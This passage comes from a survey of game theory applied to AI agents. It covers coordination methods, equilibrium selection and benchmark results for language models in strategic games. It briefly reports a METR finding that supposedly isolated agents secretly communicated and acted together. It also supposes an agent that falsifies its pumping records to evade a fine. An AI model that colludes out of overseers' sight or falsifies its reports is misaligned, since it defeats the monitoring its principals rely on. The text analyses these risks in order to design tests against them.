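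A focal point works only if the same option stands out to all the players, and different options may stand out to language models than to people. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave models 28 multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Players picked an option in one condition, guessed what a partner had picked in another, and in a third earned points only if both chose the same option. The researchers tested more than 20 models, running each question 90 times with the options in three orders.

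Each group's score is the chance that two randomly chosen members gave the same answer, multiplied by the number of options. Random answers score about 1, and perfect agreement on a question with five options scores 5. The table gives average scores. Each row for models pools answers from a single family, so it measures coordination among related models.

| Group | Amsterdam, pick | Amsterdam, coordinate | Nottingham, pick | Nottingham, coordinate |
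|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.12 | 1.85 | 1.20 | 2.18 |
| Llama models | 2.02 | 2.24 | 2.21 | 2.50 |
| Qwen models | 1.77 | 1.92 | 1.99 | 2.14 |

The models match or beat people at coordinating, but most of their score comes from giving similar answers even when they have no reason to match. Having a reason to match raises people's scores by 0.73 and 0.98, but raises the Llama models' scores by only 0.22 and 0.29. When Aharon and colleagues pooled models from different families, which is closer to having agents from different companies, people clearly did better than the models on the Nottingham questions.

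People trying to coordinate overwhelmingly chose Saturday night from a list of Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening, while the models split between two answers. Given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people mostly chose 2000, but many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number in the list.

Instructions can change which options are salient to a model. When a prompt told the models that they and their partners were people from Nottingham, the models' score on the question about times of the week rose to 4.74 out of 5. More reasoning didn't help. GPT-oss-120B often reasoned at length and then chose the first option on the list, which is no use for coordinating with partners who see the list in a different order.

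Two groups can each coordinate well among themselves and still fail to coordinate with each other. On a question that listed Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people trying to coordinate favoured Florida and scored 2.88. Models prompted to choose the most distinctive option almost always chose Ontario, the only one outside the United States, and scored 2.86. The scores were nearly equal, but a person paired with a model would usually have failed to coordinate.

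Aharon and colleagues also used a game with conflicting interests, in which each of two players assigns every disc on a board to themselves or the other player. If they agree about a disc, its owner gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of its value. With five discs there are 32 equilibria, one for each way of dividing them. Against the recorded choices of university students, GPT-oss-120B averaged 28.5 and the students averaged 32.0. The smaller GPT-oss-20B also averaged 28.5, but the students' average fell to 18.8, so its poorer coordination lowered only the students' average. Most of these results come from open models, several of them from 2024, and newer models' choices may more closely match what stands out to people.

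### Training without arbitrary conventions

Designers can also train agents to avoid conventions that a stranger couldn't guess. Agents that train together often invent such conventions in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give a limited number of hints about colours and numbers. For instance, a hint about red cards might come to mean "discard your oldest card." Agents that trained together understand this hint, but an agent from another training run may have learned to use a hint about blue cards for the same message.

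Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) illustrate the problem with a ten-lever game in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Two players who can't communicate each pull one lever. If both pull the same lever, they get a reward of 1 for any of the first nine and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents trained through self-play settle on one of the nine. Two agents from separate runs then match one time in nine, for an average reward of 0.11. They would get 0.9 by both choosing the tenth lever, which is the only one that both can single out.

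Other-play leads agents to this choice by shuffling labels during training. Each time two copies of an agent play, the program randomly relabels the interchangeable items for one of them, such as the nine levers or Hanabi's colours. If *J* is the team's score, *π* is the agent's strategy and *φ* is a random relabelling, training maximises the average of

*J*(*π*, *φ*(*π*)).

An agent that always pulls the third lever now matches its relabelled copy only one time in nine, while one that always pulls the tenth matches every time and gets 0.9.

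In Hanabi, agents trained with a leading self-play method scored about 24 out of 25 with their training partners but only about 2.5 with agents from other runs of the same method. Adding other-play and training the agents to predict facts about their own cards raised their score with agents from other runs to about 22.

Developers must agree to use the method and know which parts of a game are interchangeable. The method is also less useful when the players' interests conflict. In symmetric Chicken, the only equilibrium that treats both drivers alike is the mixed one, and both would do better with a shared signal.

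### Regularised training

Another approach changes the training objective until only one equilibrium is left. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DICE*, apply this to teams of language models, which often waver between different ways of dividing up a task. They give each agent a bonus for keeping its choices random. In a simple game, an agent then chooses action *a* with probability proportional to

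exp(*u*(*a*)/*α*),

where *u*(*a*) is the action's expected payoff and *α*, the temperature, sets the size of the bonus. At low temperatures, agents nearly always choose the best action, and at high temperatures, they choose almost at random. In a quantal response equilibrium, every agent chooses in this way given how the others choose.

Xie and colleagues show the effect in a game where two players each choose left or right. They get 1 each if both choose left, 0.7 each if both choose right, and nothing if they differ. At low temperatures there are three equilibria, but above about 0.261 there is only one, in which both usually choose left but sometimes fail to match. Solving the equation at that temperature gives each player about a 97.5% chance of choosing left and an average payoff of 0.95. At a temperature of 0.425, the average falls to 0.75.

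The equilibrium that remains may not be the better one. In the reservoir game with a fine of 1.5, the same formula gives a single equilibrium once the temperature exceeds about 0.14, and in that equilibrium both agents nearly always take. With a fine of 2.5, both nearly always restrain. Randomness makes partners less predictable, so in this game it favours the safer action. A designer should check which equilibrium this method will favour before relying on it.

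For larger games, Xie and colleagues prove that the equilibrium is unique if the lowest temperature exceeds a measure of how strongly the agents' incentives depend on one another. They could check this condition directly only in a text version of Hanabi, where they froze two small language models and trained an added component to make the decisions. The agents scored 18.7 with regularisation and 14.3 without it. Quadrupling the temperature made the condition easier to meet but reduced the score to 15.4.

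On planning tasks, the agents sometimes settled on a consistent but poor convention, such as producing plans that made sense but broke strict requirements. The method also assumes that one developer trains the whole team. Companies that train their agents separately would still have to agree on the temperature and the payoffs it applies to.

### What happened when self-play agents met people

Experiments with the video game Overcooked show how much the choice of equilibrium can matter. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Carroll, Shah and colleagues used a simplified version of the game, in which two cooks share a kitchen and score points by delivering soup. Agents trained in self-play did very well with copies of themselves but much worse with people. They played as if their partners would follow the routines learned in self-play, and people didn't.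 Agents trained with a model of human play, built from recorded games, did better with people than the self-play agents did.

In two-player poker, the minimax guarantee protects a program when its opponent does something unexpected, but in a cooperative game, a partner's unexpected action can ruin the result for both.

Later work reduced the need for human data. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained an agent with varied partners, including earlier, less skilled versions of those partners. The agent learned to adapt to different habits and skill levels, and it worked better with people than agents trained through self-play did.

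Xie and colleagues report that a team of fine-tuned language models with 8 billion parameters each scored 114.4 in Overcooked self-play and 114.9 with unfamiliar partners. This is weak evidence that regularisation solved the problem, because a similar team that coordinated by debate also did no worse with unfamiliar partners (108.5) than in self-play (101.3). GPT-4-Turbo, included only for reference, fell from 182.7 in self-play to 144.0 with unfamiliar partners but still beat both teams. A small drop from self-play to cross-play therefore doesn't show that an agent is a good partner.

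In Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe and need one another's support to advance. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA through self-play, without human data. DORA was superhuman in a two-player version of the game. In the seven-player version without messages, it did less well among agents that had learned from human games, and those agents did very badly among copies of DORA. The researchers took this as strong evidence that the game has several incompatible equilibria.

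A later agent, Diplodocus, combined self-play with a penalty for straying from a model of human play. Its formula resembles the one above, except that it also multiplies each action's weight by how often people choose that action. This pulls the agent towards conventions people already use. Two versions of Diplodocus played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, and both averaged a higher score than anyone who played more than two games. In 2022, Meta's Cicero extended this approach to the full game, in which players negotiate in writing. In 40 online games, it scored more than twice the average of its human opponents.

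These results support anchoring an agent's training to human behaviour when the agent will work with people. They are less useful for agents that mostly interact with other agents, because no established body of human play covers those interactions.

### Limiting the damage when selection fails

None of these methods guarantees that agents from different companies will choose the same equilibrium, so the companies may also want to make a mismatch less harmful. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed one way to do this, called a safe Pareto improvement, in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021). It is a change to the agents' instructions that is certain to leave every principal at least as well off, however the agents would have played the original game.

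Suppose two companies' agents negotiate a contract, and each can insist on its terms or yield. The game is symmetric Chicken. If both agents yield, each company gets 4. If only one insists, its company gets 5 and the other gets 3. If both insist, the companies go to court and get 0 each. The companies then agree to use an arbitrator instead of going to court, which would leave each with 2. But they instruct their agents to choose as though insisting together would still lead to court.

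The agents then face the same decision as before and behave the same way. Three of the four outcomes are unchanged and the fourth is better for both companies. If the agents have chosen incompatible equilibria and always insist, each company now gets 2 instead of 0. The companies don't need to predict how their agents will play.

The improvement does depend on the agents following this instruction. The table compares the results when the agents play the mixed equilibrium.

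| If both agents insist | How the agents value that outcome | Chance that each insists | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court, 0 each | 0 | 1/4 | 3.75 |
| Arbitration, 2 each | 0 | 1/4 | 3.875 |
| Arbitration, 2 each | 2 | 1/2 | 3.5 |

In the last row, the agents act on the actual harm from conflict. They insist more often because conflict is less harmful, and both companies do worse than they did without the arbitrator.

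Each company also has a reason to cheat. If the other agent still insists a quarter of the time, a company that secretly tells its own agent to insist every time gets 4.25 on average. The companies therefore need a way to check each other's instructions.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also study cases where the new instructions change the game's structure. These cases require more assumptions about the agents, for example that the agents play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels. They show that finding safe improvements can be computationally hard under such assumptions.

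The companies also have to agree on what will replace the court case. They could choose a settlement worth 2 to each, or one worth 1 to the first company and 3 to the second. Both would be safe improvements, but the companies may disagree about which is fair. If they can't agree, they play the original game and are no worse off.

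## Testing whether deployed agents hold to the equilibrium

Agreeing on an equilibrium doesn't ensure that the agents will play it. An agent may misjudge its best response, follow a different convention from its partners, or react to wording that its developer thought harmless. Designers can detect these failures only by testing, and they first have to decide what to measure.

### What to measure

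An agent's gain from deviating is how much more it could have earned by switching to its best response while the others kept their strategies. If the agents play the strategies *s*, agent *i*'s gain is

max *u*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ′, *s*₋ᵢ) − *u*ᵢ(*s*),

where the maximum runs over all its possible strategies *s*ᵢ′. The strategies form a Nash equilibrium exactly when this gain is zero for every agent.

The welfare shortfall is the difference between the best possible total payoff and the total the agents achieved. A designer can replace the total with another welfare function. The cross-play drop is how much worse agents do with partners from other developers than with copies of themselves.

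The first two measures can disagree, as the reservoir game shows.

| Game and behaviour | Each agent's gain from deviating | Welfare shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| No fine, both restrain | 1 | 0 |
| No fine, both take | 0 | 2 |
| Fine of 2, both restrain | 0 | 0 |
| Fine of 2, both take | 0 | 6 |

A designer who measured only the gain from deviating would approve agents that drain the reservoir. Measuring only welfare would lead the designer to approve restraint without a fine, even though either company could gain 1 by replacing its agent.

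Real agents are rarely this consistent. Suppose that, with a fine of 2, the records show agent A restraining in 90% of seasons and agent B in 80%, independently of each other. A could gain only 0.06 per season by always restraining, and B could gain 0.16. The companies' total is 6.58, 1.42 below the best possible, so occasional lapses reduce the total by far more than either agent could recover by changing its own behaviour.

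In repeated games, records of ordinary play may never show how an agent responds to a violation, so a tester has to cause one and observe the response. The tester can also replace one agent with a new one trained to earn as much as possible against the others. If the new agent earns more than the original did, a profitable deviation exists. If it doesn't, a better-trained agent might still find one.

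### High-stakes scenarios

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often language models reach the best joint outcome in stories about serious decisions. In one story, two rival defence ministers each decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment. Each minister does better by speeding up, whatever the other chooses, but both prefer mutual limits to an arms race. A model reads the story from one minister's side and recommends an action, then does the same from the other side without seeing its first answer. The two recommendations determine the outcome.

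The benchmark has 1,535 such scenarios, each based on one of six two-player games. Across 15 models, the recommendations missed the outcome with the highest total payoff in 39% of cases. The table gives averages for each game. In the battle of the sexes, both players want to choose the same option but prefer different ones. In the no-conflict game, one action is best for both players.

| Game | Scenarios | Best total payoff | Nash equilibrium | Change in cross-play |
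|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 490 | 47% | 32% | −13 points |
| Chicken | 379 | 77% | 13% | −1 |
| Stag hunt | 317 | 57% | 76% | −7 |
| Coordination | 180 | 80% | 80% | −8 |
| Battle of the sexes | 141 | 47% | 49% | +6 |
| No conflict | 28 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

In the stag hunt, the models reached an equilibrium in 76% of cases. They chose the better equilibrium in 57% and the safe but worse one in about 19%. In the other 24%, the two recommendations didn't match or the model gave no usable answer. The models therefore failed to reach an equilibrium more often than they settled on the worse one, even though each model was paired with itself.

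Differences between models were large, and more capable models didn't consistently do better. The table shows how often six of the models reached the best total payoff. The last column gives the change, over all games, when a model played with one of the other 14.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | All games | Change in cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 70% | 87% | −21 points |
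| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 84% | 81% | −17 |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% | 63% | −4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9% | 31% | 46% | +1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% | 35% | +4 |
| Qwen3 30B | 13% | 38% | 33% | +5 |

The models that did best with copies of themselves lost the most with other partners. In the prisoner's dilemma, Claude 4.5 Opus reached mutual cooperation with itself 98% of the time but only about 54% of the time with other models, because many of them defected. The exception was battle of the sexes, where a different partner can help because two copies of a model often each insist on their own preferred option.

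Cobben and colleagues calculated the cross-play results by combining answers from the self-play runs, which they could do because no model had any information about its partner. The results therefore show how well the models' tendencies fit together, but not how a model would adapt to a partner it could observe.

### How much the wording matters

The same model can cooperate when a game is presented as a story and defect when given only the payoffs. When Cobben and colleagues reduced prisoner's dilemma stories to their payoffs, the models chose mutual defection in about 91% of cases on average. Claude 4.5 Opus went from cooperating in 98% of cases to never reaching mutual cooperation. Keeping the stories and adding numerical payoffs had a smaller effect. In the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken combined, equilibrium play rose by 7.7 percentage points and the best outcome became 10.6 points less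 common.

Shuffling the options in the coordination scenarios also made the models match 10.5 points less often. Some of their earlier success had come from choosing the first option listed.

These effects are a problem for anyone who tests an agent before deployment. A company might test its pumping agent with a description of the town and the river, then deploy it with a table of revenues. The game would be the same, but the company could predict little about the deployed agent's behavior from the test.

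Cobben and colleagues also tried to improve outcomes by adding text about messages, contracts, penalties, payments or a mediator. The mediator text had the largest effect, raising the share of best outcomes by an average of 31 percentage points across six models. But this text only said that a respected mediator recommended an action, which was always the model's part in an outcome with high joint welfare. The result is evidence that models often follow good advice from a trusted source, but not that they would hand control to a mediator, as the players in Tewolde and colleagues' experiments could.

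In Chicken, adding the contract text raised the crash rate from 6% to 38%. The text given to each player said only that a binding contract committed the other to swerve, so many models went straight. Neither player was actually bound. Real contracts would have prevented these crashes by making both drivers swerve, so the result is better evidence of the danger of false assurances than of the danger of contracts.

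GPT-5.1 wrote the scenarios and filtered them for quality, and was also one of the models tested. A mechanical check found the right order of payoffs in 99.7% of the scenarios, and two members of the research team agreed on the type of game in 26 of 30 sampled scenarios. These checks support the scenarios' mathematical structure more than their realism. The models also only gave advice, in a single round, with two actions to choose from.

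Re-running 13 of the models five times on a sample of scenarios changed the overall scores very little. The other two, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast, could not be re-run because their developers had already withdrawn them. This limits any such test in practice, since a result applies only to the version tested and companies often replace their agents.

### What copies can do without communicating

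An agent that knows its partner is a copy has a reason to cooperate that the definition of Nash equilibrium leaves out. The definition holds the partner's action fixed, but a copy working through the same problem will probably reach the same answer, so the agent may expect both actions to change together. Two copies that reason this way in the reservoir game would both show restraint. Identical programs can also cooperate in program equilibrium, but there each program can check the other's code.

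In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 13 models in about 53,000 single-round games. They told each model that its partners were running the same model and that it should maximise its own reward. The copies could not communicate. Each copy gave its probability of choosing each action. The researchers rotated the action labels so that always choosing the first option would not count as coordination.

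They scored each pair of copies by comparing its total payoff, *a*, with three reference points: the best total in the game, *O*, the worst total, *W*, and the total in the worst symmetric equilibrium, *N*. In a symmetric equilibrium, all players use the same strategy. The score is

(*a* − *N*)/(*O* − *N*) if *a* is at least *N*, and (*a* − *N*)/(*N* − *W*) otherwise.

In the original reservoir game, *O* is 8, *N* is 6 and *W* is 5. A pair of agents scores 1 if both restrain, 0 if both take, and −1 if one restrains and the other takes.

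Two models that run on their developers' servers did well in the two-player games. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best joint outcome in five of the seven types of game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1 in four types and between 0.47 and 0.60 in the other three, which included the prisoner's dilemma. But in Tewolde and colleagues' experiments, recent models almost always defected in a prisoner's dilemma without a mechanism. Knowing that the partner is a copy may explain much of the difference, although the models and prompts also differed.

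The other 11 models were smaller and openly downloadable. Most made partial gains in the prisoner's dilemma, but several failed badly in games that required the players to choose different actions. Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 4B all scored below −0.5 in the simplest game of this kind, because the two copies tended to reason alike and pick the same action, which helps in games where they need to match.

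Two copies of a model with exactly the same information can act differently only by chance, so GPT-5.6 Luna must have used something that distinguished the players to score at least 0.86 in this game. It most likely used the labels "player 1" and "player 2". Designers could make such a tie-breaker explicit, for instance by giving each delivery robot a serial number and a rule that the robot with the lower number goes first.

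Larger groups did much worse. Sinishaw and colleagues formed two teams of two or three agents, and the payoffs depended on how many agents on each team chose each action. With two actions, most models scored below zero when the teams had to match each other's choices or avoid overloading a shared resource. With three actions, nearly all scores were below zero. The main exception was a game in which each team needed a certain number of agents to choose an action. The researchers left the two server-based models out of the team games because of cost, so these results don't show whether stronger models have the same difficulty.

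A positive score also means less when a game has several equilibria, because *N* is the total payoff in the worst symmetric one. In the reservoir game with a fine of 2, the agents get a total of 2 if both take, while a mismatched pair gets 3. The mismatched pair would score (3 − 2)/(8 − 2), or about 0.17, and appear to beat Nash equilibrium even though the agents had failed to coordinate and one company got nothing.

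### Repeated play

Single-round tests can't show whether agents punish violations or forgive them. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had models play many two-player games over several rounds. GPT-4 did well in games that reward self-interest, but in the prisoner's dilemma it kept defecting after its partner defected once. In the battle of the sexes, it failed to take turns with a partner that alternated between the two options. It did better when the researchers asked it to predict the partner's move before choosing its own.

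Either habit would be a problem for the water companies. One false alarm could end cooperation with an agent that never forgives, and an agent that can't take turns might never join an equilibrium that depends on a schedule.

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, used Gemini Pro to study repeated games in more detail. In one game, two agents each decide how much of a good to buy. Each unit is worth 15 to an agent, and the price per unit equals the total amount the two agents buy. If agent 1 buys *x*₁ and agent 2 buys *x*₂, agent 1 gets

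15*x*₁ − *x*₁(*x*₁ + *x*₂).

In the equilibrium of a single round, each agent buys 5 and gets a payoff of 25. If both bought only 3.75, the price would fall and each would get about 28.1. But an agent whose partner buys 3.75 does best by deviating to 5.625, which raises its payoff by about 3.5, to about 31.6.

The agents started by buying 5 each. One cut its purchase to 4 in the second round, the other followed, and by the fifth round both were buying 3.75. To test how they would handle a violation, Yao and colleagues made one agent's partner buy 5.625 in the sixth round. The agent punished the violation by raising its own purchase to 5, then forgave it by returning to 3.75 when the partner cut back to 2.5.

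The agents' purchases can show how much weight they seem to give to each other's payoffs. If agent 1 buys slightly more, its own payoff changes at a rate of 15 − 2*x*₁ − *x*₂, and its partner's falls at a rate of *x*₂. Its purchase is therefore the best choice for an agent that gives its partner's payoff a weight of

*θ* = (15 − 2*x*₁ − *x*₂)/*x*₂.

When agent 1 bought 4 and agent 2 bought 5, agent 1's choice implied a weight of 0.4 on agent 2's payoff, relative to its own. When both bought 3.75, the weight was 1, as if each agent cared equally about both payoffs. Near the end of the game, the weight fell to 0.6 in the ninth round and to zero in the last. An agent that cared about its partner's payoff would have no reason to stop in the last round, so the earlier restraint looks more like an attempt to secure future cooperation.

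Even that investment isn't an equilibrium strategy when both agents know which round is last, because they have no reason to cooperate in that round and therefore none in any earlier round. The agents earned more because they didn't follow this reasoning all the way.

The instructions strongly influenced these results. Agents instructed to maximise only their current-round payoff moved to the equilibrium. Those instructed to maximise their payoff over all rounds, without further advice, changed their actions slowly, and the result depended on their random first moves. In a related game, where agents bid for shares of a resource, the prompt for cooperation included an explanation that lower bids would benefit everyone and instructions to match low bids and punish high ones. That experiment shows that a model can carry out a cooperative strategy, but not that it would find one by itself.

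Lower bids also hurt the seller. In the equilibrium of the bidding game, two agents who each value the whole resource at 2 both bid 0.5. If they cooperate by bidding 0.1 each, the seller's revenue falls from 1 to 0.2. A test that counted only the agents' payoffs would record this as a success.

With more than two agents, cooperation survived when each agent could see what every other agent did. It failed when agents could see only the total, even though the total was all they needed to work out their own payoffs. Yao and colleagues suggest that agents judge fairness by comparing themselves with others. Agents that see only a total also can't tell which agent broke an agreement, so they can't single it out for punishment.

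### When agents do better by not playing the equilibrium

Two agents that both cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma earn more than they would in equilibrium. This is good for their principals while it lasts, and a designer has no reason to train the agents out of it. Whether the designer can rely on their cooperation depends on why they cooperate.

An agent may care about something the listed payoffs leave out, such as civilians who would suffer in an arms race. In that case, the tester has written down the wrong game, and cooperation may be an equilibrium of the one the agent is playing. Cobben and colleagues found some evidence for this when they had another model classify the reasoning behind 12,255 decisions by four models. Appeals to total welfare were 21 percentage points more common in decisions that led to the best outcome, while reasoning about maximising one's own payoff was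 27 points less common. But written reasoning may not reflect what caused a decision. A concern for others that disappears when the story is removed is also a weak basis for a lasting arrangement.

Agents may also cooperate because they expect their partners to reason as they do. This works among real copies but fails if a partner only claims to be a copy. Or they may cooperate out of a habit learned in training, which the next version of the model may not have.

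In each case, another company may profit from using a different agent. Companies can therefore use the gain from deviating to measure the incentive to abandon their agents' good behaviour. A regulator can use it to work out how large a penalty would make that behaviour an equilibrium.

### Deviations by groups

A Nash equilibrium guarantees only that no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In 1959, Robert Aumann proposed a stricter standard, strong equilibrium, in which no group of players can all do better by changing their strategies together while everyone else keeps theirs.

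In the stag hunt, both hunters choosing stag is a strong equilibrium because each already gets the highest payoff in the game. Both choosing hare is not a strong equilibrium, because they would gain by switching to stag together. The original reservoir game has no strong equilibrium. If both agents take, they would gain by restraining together, and in every other outcome one agent could gain by changing its action alone.

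Strong equilibrium is often too demanding, partly because it counts agreements that their members would immediately break. In 1987, Douglas Bernheim, Bezalel Peleg and Michael Whinston proposed a weaker standard called coalition-proof equilibrium. It counts a joint deviation only if no smaller group within the coalition would then want to deviate again in a way that itself passes this test. In the reservoir game, two agents that agree to restrain would each be tempted to take, so their agreement doesn't count, and both taking is coalition-proof.

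The milder standard applies when agents can talk but can't make binding agreements. If they can sign contracts or read each other's code, agreements that would otherwise collapse may hold, so a designer has to consider the stricter standard.

Testing every possible group becomes impractical as the number of agents grows. Five agents can form 26 groups of two or more, and 20 agents can form more than a million. A tester has to concentrate on the groups most likely to act together, such as agents that share an owner, a private communication channel or an underlying model.

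### One model advising many players

*Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which many players take advice from a few AI providers. Clients meet at random to play a game and always follow their provider's advice. Each provider tries to maximise the total payoff of its own clients, and nobody knows which provider advises their opponent.

If each provider advises only one side of the game, such as only buyers, the equilibria are the same as without providers. If a provider advises both sides, its clients sometimes play each other, and it can then change both players' actions at once, like a coalition that never breaks up.

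Suppose many pairs of companies, one upstream and one downstream, play the original reservoir game. A large provider advises 90% of the companies on each side, and a small provider advises the other 10%. The small provider's clients do best by taking. The large provider can choose among three instructions.

| Large provider's instruction | Average payoff of its clients |
|---|---|
| Everyone restrains | 4 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 3.6 |
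| Everyone takes | 3 |
| One side restrains, the other takes | (0 + 4.8)/2 = 2.4 |

The large provider does best by telling everyone to restrain. Its clients usually meet each other, so it would bear most of the harm from taking. The small provider's clients usually meet a company that restrains, so they get 5 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.1 = 4.8 on average. The large provider makes cooperation possible, but its clients earn less than the small provider's.

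Shaki and colleagues find the same pattern in their example, where all payoffs are losses. The large provider's clients lose 2.3 on average, and the small provider's lose 0.4. Shaki and colleagues also prove that in a prisoner's dilemma with two providers, the larger provider's clients do worse in equilibrium once its share is big enough.

In practice, clients would notice this and might switch to the small provider. In the reservoir example, restraint gives each of the large provider's clients a payoff of four times the provider's market share, while taking gives them 3. If that share fell below 75%, the provider would do better by telling its clients to take, and cooperation would end. A client could also stay with the large provider but ignore its advice, raising their own payoff from 3.6 to 4.8. Shaki and colleagues assume fixed market shares and complete obedience, so their model doesn't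 cover either possibility.

When players want to be in the majority, clients of a provider that advises a large share of players do better. Suppose three players each choose 0 or 1, and those who made the more popular choice split a prize of 100. One provider advises 90% of the players in each position, and another advises the remaining 10%. Each provider tosses a coin and gives all its clients the same instruction. When the coins agree, every player gets 33.3. When they differ, a client of the large provider is usually in the majority and gets 36 on average, while a client of the small one gets about 9.3. Over both cases, the large provider's clients average about 34.7 and the small provider's about 21.3.

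A provider can also do best with a medium share of the players. In another of the paper's examples, ten players compete for a prize that goes only to groups of exactly four who choose the same action. A provider with four clients does better per client than one with five, because the larger provider always has a client left over. A tester therefore has to look at the game before assuming that agents sharing a model will do better or worse than independent ones.

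The repeated version of this model also has an attribution problem. Suppose three providers have agreed that all their clients will show restraint, and 1% of companies take anyway. Everyone can see that some provider broke the agreement, but not which one, so nobody knows whom to punish. Even so, Shaki and colleagues prove that an approximate version of the folk theorem holds, so the providers can sustain a wide range of agreements.

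The method investigates one provider at a time. That provider makes occasional test deviations at secret, random times, while the others are supposed to keep to the agreement. If a deviation is larger than the provider could have caused alone, another provider must be involved, so the investigation moves to the next one. If deviations are too frequent but never that large, the others punish the provider under investigation. The proof requires every provider to know the others' market shares, and real providers might need a long time to gather enough evidence.

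### Actions the game leaves out

A test that limits an agent to two actions can't show whether it would take a third. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that supposedly isolated agents had communicated and acted together. A model that treated those agents as independent players would have left out their communication and joint action, which mattered most.

The original calculation for the reservoir game is correct if agents can only take or restrain, but an agent might also be able to take and falsify its pumping records. Suppose that, with a fine of 2, falsifying the records lowers the agent's payoff by *c* and always avoids the fine. An agent that takes and falsifies while the other restrains gets 5 − *c*, compared with 4 for restraining. Restraint is still an equilibrium if *c* is at least 1, but not if *c* is smaller.

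Designers can look for such actions by giving agents realistic tools in a closed environment and recording everything the agents do. Designers can also restrict the agents' actions, for example by having a separate meter record the pumping. Such restrictions make the real game more like the one the designers analysed, which is easier than listing every action a capable agent might discover.

### Human partners

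The usual definition of equilibrium also assumes that every player maximises an average payoff, but people often don't. According to prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed, people choosing between gambles tend to judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, dislike losses more than they like equal gains, and give small probabilities too much weight.

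This can change how people play in the reservoir game. With a fine of 2, an agent that maximises its average payoff restrains if it thinks the other will restrain with probability above 1/2. Suppose a person treats 1, the payoff when both take, as the reference point and counts losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains, a typical estimate. Restraining then offers a gain of 3 with probability *p* or a loss of 1. Taking offers a gain of 2 with probability *p* or no change. The person restrains only if

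3*p* − 2.25(1 − *p*) > 2*p*,

which means that *p* must be above about 0.69. Mutual restraint is still an equilibrium, but a person needs stronger reassurance than the agent does. A regulator who set the fine with only AI agents in mind might find that human managers kept taking.

Some games have no ordinary Nash equilibrium for players who follow prospect theory. Nash's theorem assumes that players are willing to randomise between equally good actions, but these players may find two actions equally good and still dislike every mixture of them. If a game's only equilibrium requires randomising, it may not exist for them. Theorists can restore existence by treating the probabilities as the players' beliefs about each other instead of as deliberate randomisation.

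Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026), in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, simulated games between an AI agent that learns to maximise its average payoff and two models of people based on prospect theory. One of these models has the payoffs from the start, and the other learns them through play. The researchers ran every pairing for 50,000 rounds and tried several ways of setting the reference point, including one based on what the opponent earns.

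In the prisoner's dilemma, every pairing with an AI agent ended in mutual defection, as did all but two of the pairings between simulated people. In one of those two, a learner that compared its earnings with its opponent's kept cooperating about 10% of the time, for reasons Waldner and colleagues could not fully explain.

The prisoner's dilemma is a weak test of prospect theory, because defecting is better whatever the other player does, and changing the reference point doesn't alter that. The simulations also didn't reproduce the fair amount of cooperation that Holt and Roth report in prisoner's dilemma experiments with people. An agent tuned to such simulated partners would learn to expect defection, and could then provoke it in real people who would otherwise have cooperated.
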